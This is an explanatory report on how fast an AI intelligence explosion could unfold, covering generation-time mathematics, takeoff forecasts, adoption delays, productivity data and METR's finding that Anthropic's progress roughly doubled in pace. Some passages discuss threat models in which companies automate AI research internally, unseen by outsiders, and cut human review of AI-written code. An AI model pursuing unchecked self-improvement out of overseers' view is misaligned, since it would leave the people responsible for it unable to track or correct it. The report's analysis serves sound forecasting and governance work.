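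Both sides expect AI to become superhuman across most fields eventually. Forethought expects this within months of an explosion in AI research, while Transformer reports that sceptics think the advances needed might take five years, 20 years or longer. If the sceptics are right, AI could be far ahead of people in programming, mathematics and AI research for years while remaining ordinary at many other kinds of work, and the singularity would come years after AI R&D is fully automated.

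## How short each round of improvement can get, and where improvement stops

Even if AI could do every research task well, its improvements would take time to have an effect. An AI system helps build a successor, which can speed up the work only after developers train and install it. The growth equation dA/dt = kA^p leaves out this delay because, in it, each tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next.

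Ord compares the process to a microphone placed near its loudspeaker. Each time the sound travels from speaker to microphone, the volume rises by one step. If the two are 30 metres apart, a step lasts about a tenth of a second, so a smooth curve describes the rising noise well enough. In AI development, a step can last months or years. Ord calls this the generation time, meaning the time from one improved AI to the next one it helps build.

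### Infinitely many rounds in a finite time

Suppose that AI starts at a finite level and every round adds a finite amount. Ord proves that its ability passes every finite level before some date, which is a mathematical singularity, exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains grow without limit when added together.

A finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity, so a singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement to finish before some date. This is possible only if the rounds' lengths add up to a finite total. The gains must also add up to infinity, or their total would limit how far AI could rise. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish in time, and their gains carry AI past every level.

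Any fixed minimum time per round makes a singularity impossible. If no round can take less than a month, at most 120 rounds fit into ten years, and 120 finite gains add up to a finite number, however large each one is. Even if rounds keep getting shorter, they may not produce a singularity. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length still grows without limit. In Solomonoff's example, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time because each takes half as long as the last.

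The theorem concerns what happens at infinity, so it can be a poor guide to anything earlier. Suppose A starts at 1 and time is measured in years. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. This process has no singularity, but A grows to a number 620 digits long in just over two years. In another, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This process does have a singularity, but A takes about 63 years to reach 100 and becomes infinite after about 101 years.

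Real rounds overlap, since researchers keep finding improvements while a new model trains. Ord shows that overlapping rounds still don't produce a singularity, using an equation in which the pace of progress depends on how capable AI was a fixed time earlier. If that delay is a month, the pace over the coming month depends only on capability levels that AI has already reached. Those levels are finite, so the month's gain is finite too, and the same is true of every later month.

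Doubling times can be misleading about how long each round takes. If each monthly round multiplies A by more than the last, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at a month. Ord therefore suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning.

### How long real rounds take

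In the three feedback loops described earlier, the main delays are about three months to train a new leading model (as of 2025), many months for new chip technology and years for new chip factories. Some rounds are much shorter or longer:

- An AI can write new tools and instructions for an existing model in seconds.
- Developers can test some kinds of further training within a day.
- Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades.

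The shortest rounds probably can't sustain an explosion on their own. An AI that repeatedly redesigned its own tools might improve at first, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stayed the same. Forethought agrees that returns to such improvements would diminish, and that the time needed to train new models would then limit the speed of progress. Before that point, it thinks effective compute could conceivably double as often as once a day, about 100 times the recent pace. It cites estimates that some of these improvements are equivalent to having 5 to 30 times more compute. Even a 30-fold gain is only about five doublings, so a company would need a steady supply of new improvements to keep up that speed for more than a week.

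### Retraining from scratch

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, concludes that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent it. A company can use better algorithms to train a more capable model on the same compute, or an equally capable model on half the compute in half the time. It could therefore use some of its gains to keep training runs short.

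Davidson's central guess is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, training runs must also become twice as fast. That requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In a very aggressive case, where a single doubling of software would otherwise double the pace, the total rises from one doubling to two.

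With the same adjustment, each doubling of software in Chan and colleagues' timetable would take 82 per cent as long as the last instead of 76 per cent, and progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. By then, a training run that used to take three months would have to take nine days, which is possible only if the company can spread the calculations over more chips at once. Davidson accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if the company can't do this, and Ord expects training times to reach a minimum eventually.

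Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model in which, when AI takes over all AI R&D, software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinite in the model, for different lengths of the first training run.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
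|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly doubles or triples these times, far more than the 20 per cent above. The 20 per cent figure is lower because it assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up, whereas the spreadsheet starts with fast software progress and long runs. Retraining therefore matters most if full automation arrives suddenly. Davidson thinks an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if the first run takes about three months, unless improvements that don't require retraining are large.

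Companies could also lengthen the rounds on purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a leading model before using it for their own AI R&D, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a takeoff model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Each delay is only two or three times as long as the wait because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

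### A ten-year rise with one-month rounds

A minimum length for each round also changes how much progress comes at the very end. On the exponent-2 hyperbola where A rises from 1 to 1,000,000 over ten years, two thirds of the doublings happen in the last five weeks, as A goes from 100 to 1,000,000. If a round takes at least a month, only one fits in those five weeks, and it would have to improve AI 10,000-fold to keep to the curve.

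The outcome depends on how much one round can achieve. Suppose a round can at most double A. The first six doublings still take nearly ten years, because each takes more than a month anyway. The other 14 take a month each, or 14 months in total instead of eight weeks. The whole rise takes 11 years, and the last half of it, which is the final doubling, takes a month rather than five minutes.

Now suppose there is no limit on the gain, and each month A rises by the amount the growth equation gives for its level at the start of the month. After ten years A has reached only 35. But each round adds more than the one before, and eight months later A passes a million in a single round that multiplies it about 240-fold. So a minimum time per round rules out infinite growth but not a late burst. Ruling out the burst as well would require a reason to think no single round can achieve very much.

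Past generations of AI fall between these two cases. Forethought estimated in 2025 that leading models came one to two years apart and that effective compute grew about tenfold a year. If software provided half of that growth, as Forethought assumes, it increased effective compute roughly three- to tenfold per generation. But developers had a year or more to make those improvements, much longer than they would have in a one-month round.

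Ord considers it quite plausible that each round would improve AI by a fixed proportion while the rounds themselves shrank to some minimum length. Progress would then go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but at a machine's pace.
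4. AI approaches a ceiling and progress levels off.

Even without a singularity, the third phase could be extremely fast. A millionfold rise takes 20 months at one doubling a month and 20 days at one doubling a day.

Progress slows in the last phase, so it is fastest before the very end. On the standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, going from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes a little over six of the early doubling times. Exponential growth that continued at the early rate until it stopped would cover the same range in about three.

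### Where improvement stops

Improvement could stop for several reasons. Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Long before AI reached those limits, it might reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Progress could also stall early because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. An explosion could therefore end far short of perfect intelligence, and different explosions could end at different levels.

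The best-known estimate of the ceiling for software comes from Forethought. The summary of its essay on the three feedback loops says better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the essay itself and a companion note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), put the figure at about 12.

The calculation starts with the human brain, which Forethought estimates does 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning. If developers use 10^29 to train the first AI as capable as a top expert, matching the efficiency of human learning would save five factors of ten. Forethought then lists ways to improve on human learning, with a guess for each:

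| Improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Far more training data than a person can take in | 10 to 100,000-fold |
| Study of relevant material only | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100-fold |
| A combination of the best human variations | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30-fold |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10-fold |

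Multiplying these guesses together gives 4 to 14 factors of ten. Forethought considered the upper figure extremely high and suspected it counted some gains twice, so it reduced the range to 4 to 10. Adding the first five factors of ten gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

This is a weak basis for a forecast. The largest guess in the table comes from applying a rule about the best amount of training data for language models to the connections in a brain, which may follow a quite different rule. The five factors of ten at the start assume that each calculation in an AI is as useful as one in a brain. When Forethought allowed for more uncertainty about the starting point, the range widened to 6 to 16 factors of ten, so its ends differ by a factor of ten billion. For comparison, the largest measured gain it found was a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training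 a model as good as GPT-2.

The effect of 13 factors of ten on ability is just as hard to estimate. Forethought equates them with about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if extra effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has in the past. Better chips might add another six factors of ten. Building more chips might add five if they ran on energy captured on Earth, or 14 if they used all the energy the sun gives off.

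A distant ceiling can also slow progress long before AI reaches it. In the model that Davidson and Tom Houlden built for Forethought, the returns to research effort, r, start at a median of 1.2 and fall by the same amount with every doubling of software, reaching zero at the ceiling. With those values, r falls below 1 and progress starts to slow after only a sixth of the possible doublings. Davidson and Houlden warn that the assumption of a steady decline could easily be very wrong, since returns might collapse much earlier or hold up until software is nearly perfect.

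### Forecasts of how long a takeoff would last

Forecasts of takeoff length use different start and end points. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, says the classic definition runs from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence, and calls both terms "very slippery". The oldest forecast in the table below is Davidson's from 2023, as reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Two others come from the AI Futures Project, which uses "Automated Coder" to mean AI that can do all of a leading AI company's coding.

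| Forecast | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of jobs, by economic value | Significantly superhuman AI | About three years until AI can do all jobs, then less than one more |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI fully automates AI R&D | No fixed end point | About 60% chance of more than 3 years of progress in under a year, and about 20% for more than 10 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance of less than a year, 60% of less than three |
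| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Automated Coder | AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 1.5 years |

The December forecast is Eli Lifland's, from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The 1.5-year figure comes from the project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that uses it "for the sake of example". The figure assumes that companies go at full speed and isn't the project's formal forecast.

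Much of the disagreement about how long takeoff would last comes from measuring it from different starting points. Davidson's 2023 forecast starts while people still do most jobs. The AI Futures Project starts at the Automated Coder, which may still be poor at choosing and interpreting experiments, so its takeoff includes the time AI needs to learn those skills. Forethought starts only after AI has learned them. An estimate of 1.5 years from the Automated Coder and a much shorter estimate from full automation could therefore both be right.

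Forethought's forecast also depends heavily on how much AI speeds up software progress at the start. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable ones that think 30 times as fast. They guess that this makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. One of their sources was a survey of five researchers, who estimated that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times as fast.

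Because software accounts for only half of recent progress in the model, fitting three years of AI progress into one requires software to improve at six times its old pace. Under the model's assumptions, the initial jump in the pace of software progress has a 60 per cent chance of being at least that large, and a 17 per cent chance of reaching 20 times, enough for ten years of progress in one. The full model, which includes later acceleration and slowdown, gives 57 and 18 per cent for the same amounts of progress, because the two effects nearly cancel out. The forecast therefore mostly reflects a guess about the initial jump and is not much evidence that progress would keep accelerating.

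Forethought also holds compute fixed, while the AI Futures Project lets it grow. The project models gains in research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, rather than relying mainly on trends in efficiency. With its median inputs, better taste alone wouldn't sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20 per cent longer than the last. The doublings got shorter in only 38 per cent of its simulations. In the others, AI can still reach superintelligence because compute keeps growing. Lifland put the chance of a fast takeoff above the model's estimate, partly because AI might also automate chip production.

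Forethought and the AI Futures Project have both compared their results with *AI 2027*, a fast-takeoff scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Forethought's model gives a roughly 20 per cent chance that an explosion would be faster than that scenario's median forecast, and the AI Futures Project's newer model gives a 38 per cent chance of one at least as fast. The gap is modest given how much of each model is guesswork. Both sets of figures are about a year old or older. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, Paul Christiano and others revised their forecasts after METR published new evidence on AI R&D in November 2026.

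Even in an 18-month takeoff, much of the progress could come near the end. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model around that figure, in which ability runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that dominates top experts. Compute doubles every six months, and by the end AI makes research ten times as fast as at the start for the same amount of compute. Under these assumptions, ability takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and about three more to reach 1.

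## How long society would take to feel the effects

Forecasts of a takeoff's length describe how fast AI's abilities would grow. People outside the AI companies would feel the effects later, because of three delays:

- The product delay is the time from a capable model to a product that people can rely on. Developers have to connect the model to other software, test it and make it cheap enough to sell.
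- The organisational delay is the time from a usable product to organisations that work differently because of it. Staff have to learn the tool, managers have to rearrange jobs, and legislators sometimes have to change the law.
- The physical delay is the time from an idea to a physical result. A new drug has to go through clinical trials, and a new factory needs permits, machinery and builders.

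The product delay hardly affects AI research, because an AI company can give its own researchers a new model before it has a polished interface or a price. The organisational delay could slow research, since AI companies also have to decide which work to hand over to AI and who will check it. The physical delay limits the supply of chips, electricity and data centres, so it would slow any takeoff that needed more of them, which a software intelligence explosion by definition does not. Drug trials and factory permits delay only the effects outside AI companies.

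### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject fast takeoff and predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing applications and adopting those applications each have their own speed limit.

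In a follow-up paper, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They point out that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it. A more capable model would not remove the obstacles to replacing that technology.

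They also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. According to slides from a talk by Narayanan, published by the World Bank, about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI makes those hours a quarter more productive, total labour productivity rises by only about 0.1 to 0.9 per cent.

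These figures are more than a year old, and the ChatGPT example also shows how quickly a delay can disappear. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began to choose between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. Millions of people had missed out on a better model because they had to pick it from a menu. A single product update solved that, but that kind of fix wouldn't work for something like reforming air traffic control.

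Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a year in which AI has advanced quickly. They expect capabilities to keep improving rapidly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. Their main example is medicine, where clinical trials will still take years even if AI designs drugs much faster. They treat this delay as the start of the analysis, because regulators and researchers might find ways to speed up testing. The physical delay therefore depends partly on rules, which people can change.

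They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. This gap is in ability rather than adoption, so if they are right, it could slow AI research itself.

The evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments to produce a paper, which the original authors graded as they would a conference submission.

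The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. A repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

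Two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and neither model is still among the strongest. The results are good evidence that agents in mid-2026 could not reliably do this kind of research. They can't show that the chasm is growing. That would require repeating the test at a later date, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to do with newer models.

### What happened when programmers got AI

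The delays should be unusually short in software, because generative AI has advanced furthest there and code doesn't need a factory. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. Using the previous year avoided comparing adopters with people who were already using AI privately.

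The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

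Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues say releases rose less because people still have to review the changes and prepare the software for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. That value would limit the gain at a single stage to 26 per cent, however much code AI wrote, if we use the earlier formula for labour and compute with equal weights on the two inputs. The limit would hold only while people still did the later stage.

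In four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but the data can't show which.

This is strong evidence of delay in the consumer software market and weaker evidence of delay in AI research. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code for training AI models. A faster training program is useful as soon as it works, even without customers. But someone still has to decide that it works, and a similar bottleneck could form at that step.

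One company's attempt to double its output shows how an organisation deals with that bottleneck. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software firm asked engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3.

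Reaching the target took ten months, even though the company did not limit spending on AI tools. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and most of the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The effect was large in newer parts of the codebase (44 per cent) and small, possibly zero, in parts begun before 2022. When He and colleagues compared AI users only with co-workers in the same months, their main estimate was that AI raised output 1.46-fold. The rest of the doubling came from changes across the whole company, which may or may not have been due to AI.

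Reviewers couldn't keep up. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company responded mainly by automating review. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, though reversals are only a crude measure of quality.

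So a human bottleneck doesn't have to last for decades. This company eased one within months by accepting less human scrutiny, and an AI company racing its competitors could do the same with its research. Organisational delays are probably much shorter in an AI company than in a hospital or a government department, though less scrutiny might also let more mistakes into the next generation of AI.

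### A large boom with a small effect on productivity

Across the economy, AI is so far much more visible in investment than in productivity. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Furman, an economist, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what GDP would have been if this spending had stayed on its earlier trend. The extra spending had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but it raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because companies import most of the equipment. Adding the stock market boom that came with it brings the total effect on GDP to about 0.6 per cent.

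These figures measure the effects of building data centres and of people feeling richer. They leave out anything AI does once the data centres are running. Furman sees early signs of higher productivity from that use, but calls them "debatable and not large". He also stresses that the simulation uses just one model, in which people form expectations from past data and not from what they see AI doing.

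Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view of productivity in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026). They found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that American productivity growth has picked up in recent years mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

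### Ability that runs ahead of its effects

People who expect a fast takeoff can accept all of this evidence and still argue that AI companies don't have to wait for the rest of the economy. As Chan and colleagues point out, a company can use an improved system for AI R&D almost immediately, and could automate much of that work without outsiders knowing.

Companies typically use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and the gap was about six months for GPT-4, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait, which Häggström (2026) criticises as far too short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The wait would not slow the company down unless it normally started using new models for research sooner.

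The gap could widen as AI gets better at research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automating scarce expertise gives a company an advantage too valuable to give up, and that selling the model would share that advantage with competitors. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. One interviewee thought a company might keep its largest model and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. These are guesses from a small group, but they fit the incentive to keep an advantage from competitors.

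Even if the gap between internal use and release stayed the same, it would hide more as progress sped up. A six-month gap now hides six months of progress, but if AI progressed ten times as fast, the same gap would hide as much progress as AI now makes in five years.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI companies depend on the outside world too. In their guide, they argue that better technical design can't overcome the external bottlenecks to building powerful AI, let alone deploying it. In his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan agrees with Reed that AI now has to learn by doing. If so, slow adoption slows AI's improvement as well as its effects.

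AI companies also need outside funding. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. An AI data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. The companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders, who will eventually want revenue from customers. They also need suitable sites and reliable electricity, which can take a long time to secure even with enough money.

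How much slow adoption matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. A takeoff of several years would need several rounds of new chips, and probably practice in many kinds of work, so it would depend on customers who found AI worth paying for. A takeoff of a few months could use chips already running and data from the company's own research. Investors have also been willing to fund AI long before its effect on productivity is clear, although they could change their minds. Slow adoption is therefore a good argument against a long takeoff that leaves the economy unchanged, but a weak one against a short takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

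### What economic statistics can reveal

Suppose a takeoff inside one company lasted from 1 January to 30 June, and the company released each model six months after first using it. Customers would get the first of these models in July, when the company already had the last. The first GDP figures for July to September would come out in late October, almost four months after the takeoff ended, and they would show little unless customers had reorganised their work within weeks.

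The usual method of measuring research makes this worse, because national accounts generally value the research a company does for itself at its cost. If AI made a research team ten times as productive on the same budget, measured research output would stay the same. GDP would rise only when the discoveries changed what companies sold or how cheaply they made it.

Weak productivity figures are therefore good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy. They are also fairly good evidence that a gradual takeoff is not far advanced, because in a slow takeoff of the kind Christiano described, growth would rise dramatically before AI far surpassed people. But they are almost no evidence about whether a fast takeoff is close, because the economy could look much the same a month before one.

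A productivity boom would be just as hard to interpret. Carollo and colleagues think productivity growth may rise over the next several years as firms learn to use AI better. That could happen even if the models stopped improving, because most firms still make little use of the ones they have.

Economic statistics are more useful for tracking what goes into AI. Spending on data centres shows roughly how fast the supply of compute is growing, and rising prices for memory chips, which Carollo and colleagues also report, show where demand exceeds production. If lenders withdrew or electricity ran short, this would show up in the figures fairly soon, and a takeoff that needed more hardware would become less likely in the near term. To detect early signs of a software intelligence explosion, governments would need data from inside the AI companies. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies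 to report measures such as the share of research contributions made by AI and how quickly algorithms become more efficient.

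## Whether AI has already sped up its own development

In 2026 METR, an outside evaluation group, got to see data of this kind. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR guesses that AI caused most of the increase.

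A doubling in the pace of progress is far short of an intelligence explosion, but if AI caused it, the feedback loop has already begun to speed up progress. Other measurements from 2026 are less consistent. AI has sped up some kinds of public discovery and not others, and OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text show a much sharper break in trend than benchmarks do.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

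METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR relied only on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

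Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying the details could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the gaps, which include estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

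Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Not everyone on the team agreed with it, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

### How the index works

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark can measure progress only over a limited range, because early models score close to zero on a hard test and later ones score close to 100 per cent. Epoch AI therefore designed the ECI to combine many tests of different difficulty into one scale that covers all their ranges.

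Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a mathematics index that it scaled to match the ECI. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. If a is 1, each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

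The scale works like a chess rating, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend in METR's graph as about 29 points a year. If that is twice the earlier rate, the rate before October 2025 was about 15.

METR's main estimate is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption determines how far apart two models are on the scale, and changing it gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The dispute over whether Anthropic's pace has doubled or barely changed therefore arises partly because ability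 has no natural scale.

METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The data on public models alone also fit a single jump by Anthropic with Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this a valid reading but thinks the unreleased models in METR's graph rule it out, because they continue along the steeper line. When dprkay allowed for both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the new slope was still 1.63 times the old one.

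| Data and method | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 |
| METR's other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay's jump at Mythos with a new slope from the same date | 1.63 |
| dprkay's jump at Mythos with a new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

All these figures are above 1, so some acceleration on these benchmarks is likely. But they come from the same handful of models, so they aren't independent evidence. They also cover only tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and Anthropic's benchmarks are nearly saturated.

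### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration under way in October 2026. Much of its reasoning is redacted, but in the public part METR argues partly by elimination. Faster progress usually comes from more compute, and METR is confident that the compute Anthropic uses for training did not start growing faster.

One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Now that AI can write the code, they try far more ideas. METR understands that AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So the gain comes mainly from AI helping people do research rather than doing it by itself.

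METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was not AI.

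Hiring explains the acceleration less well than it first appears to. Anthropic was already adding staff before October 2025, and if ideas get harder to find, a company needs a growing workforce just to keep progress steady. Hiring could explain an acceleration only if headcount began to grow faster or the new people were unusually good. METR saw the headcount data, but readers can't check what it showed.

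In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic models this increase more than doubles a researcher's total output, counting only the help from coding agents. The simplest such model multiplies coding and other work together, each raised to the power of its weight. If coding has a weight of one third, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or two.

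Other METR staff disagree with Kwa, and the argument holds only if each line of code is as useful and as concise as before. The study of GitHub developers in the previous section gives reason to doubt this, since lines of code rose 17-fold but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Doubling a researcher's output also doesn't double the speed at which the company's models improve, because experiments still have to wait for chips.

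Even so, METR's guess matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets an early warning threshold for automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed that threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. It also thought Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

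### A step that OpenAI took earlier

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gave a simpler explanation, which needs no feedback loop, in a comment responding to METR's report. The comment is in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024.

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score of any company also began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. When Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, the best fit on three of its four measures was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

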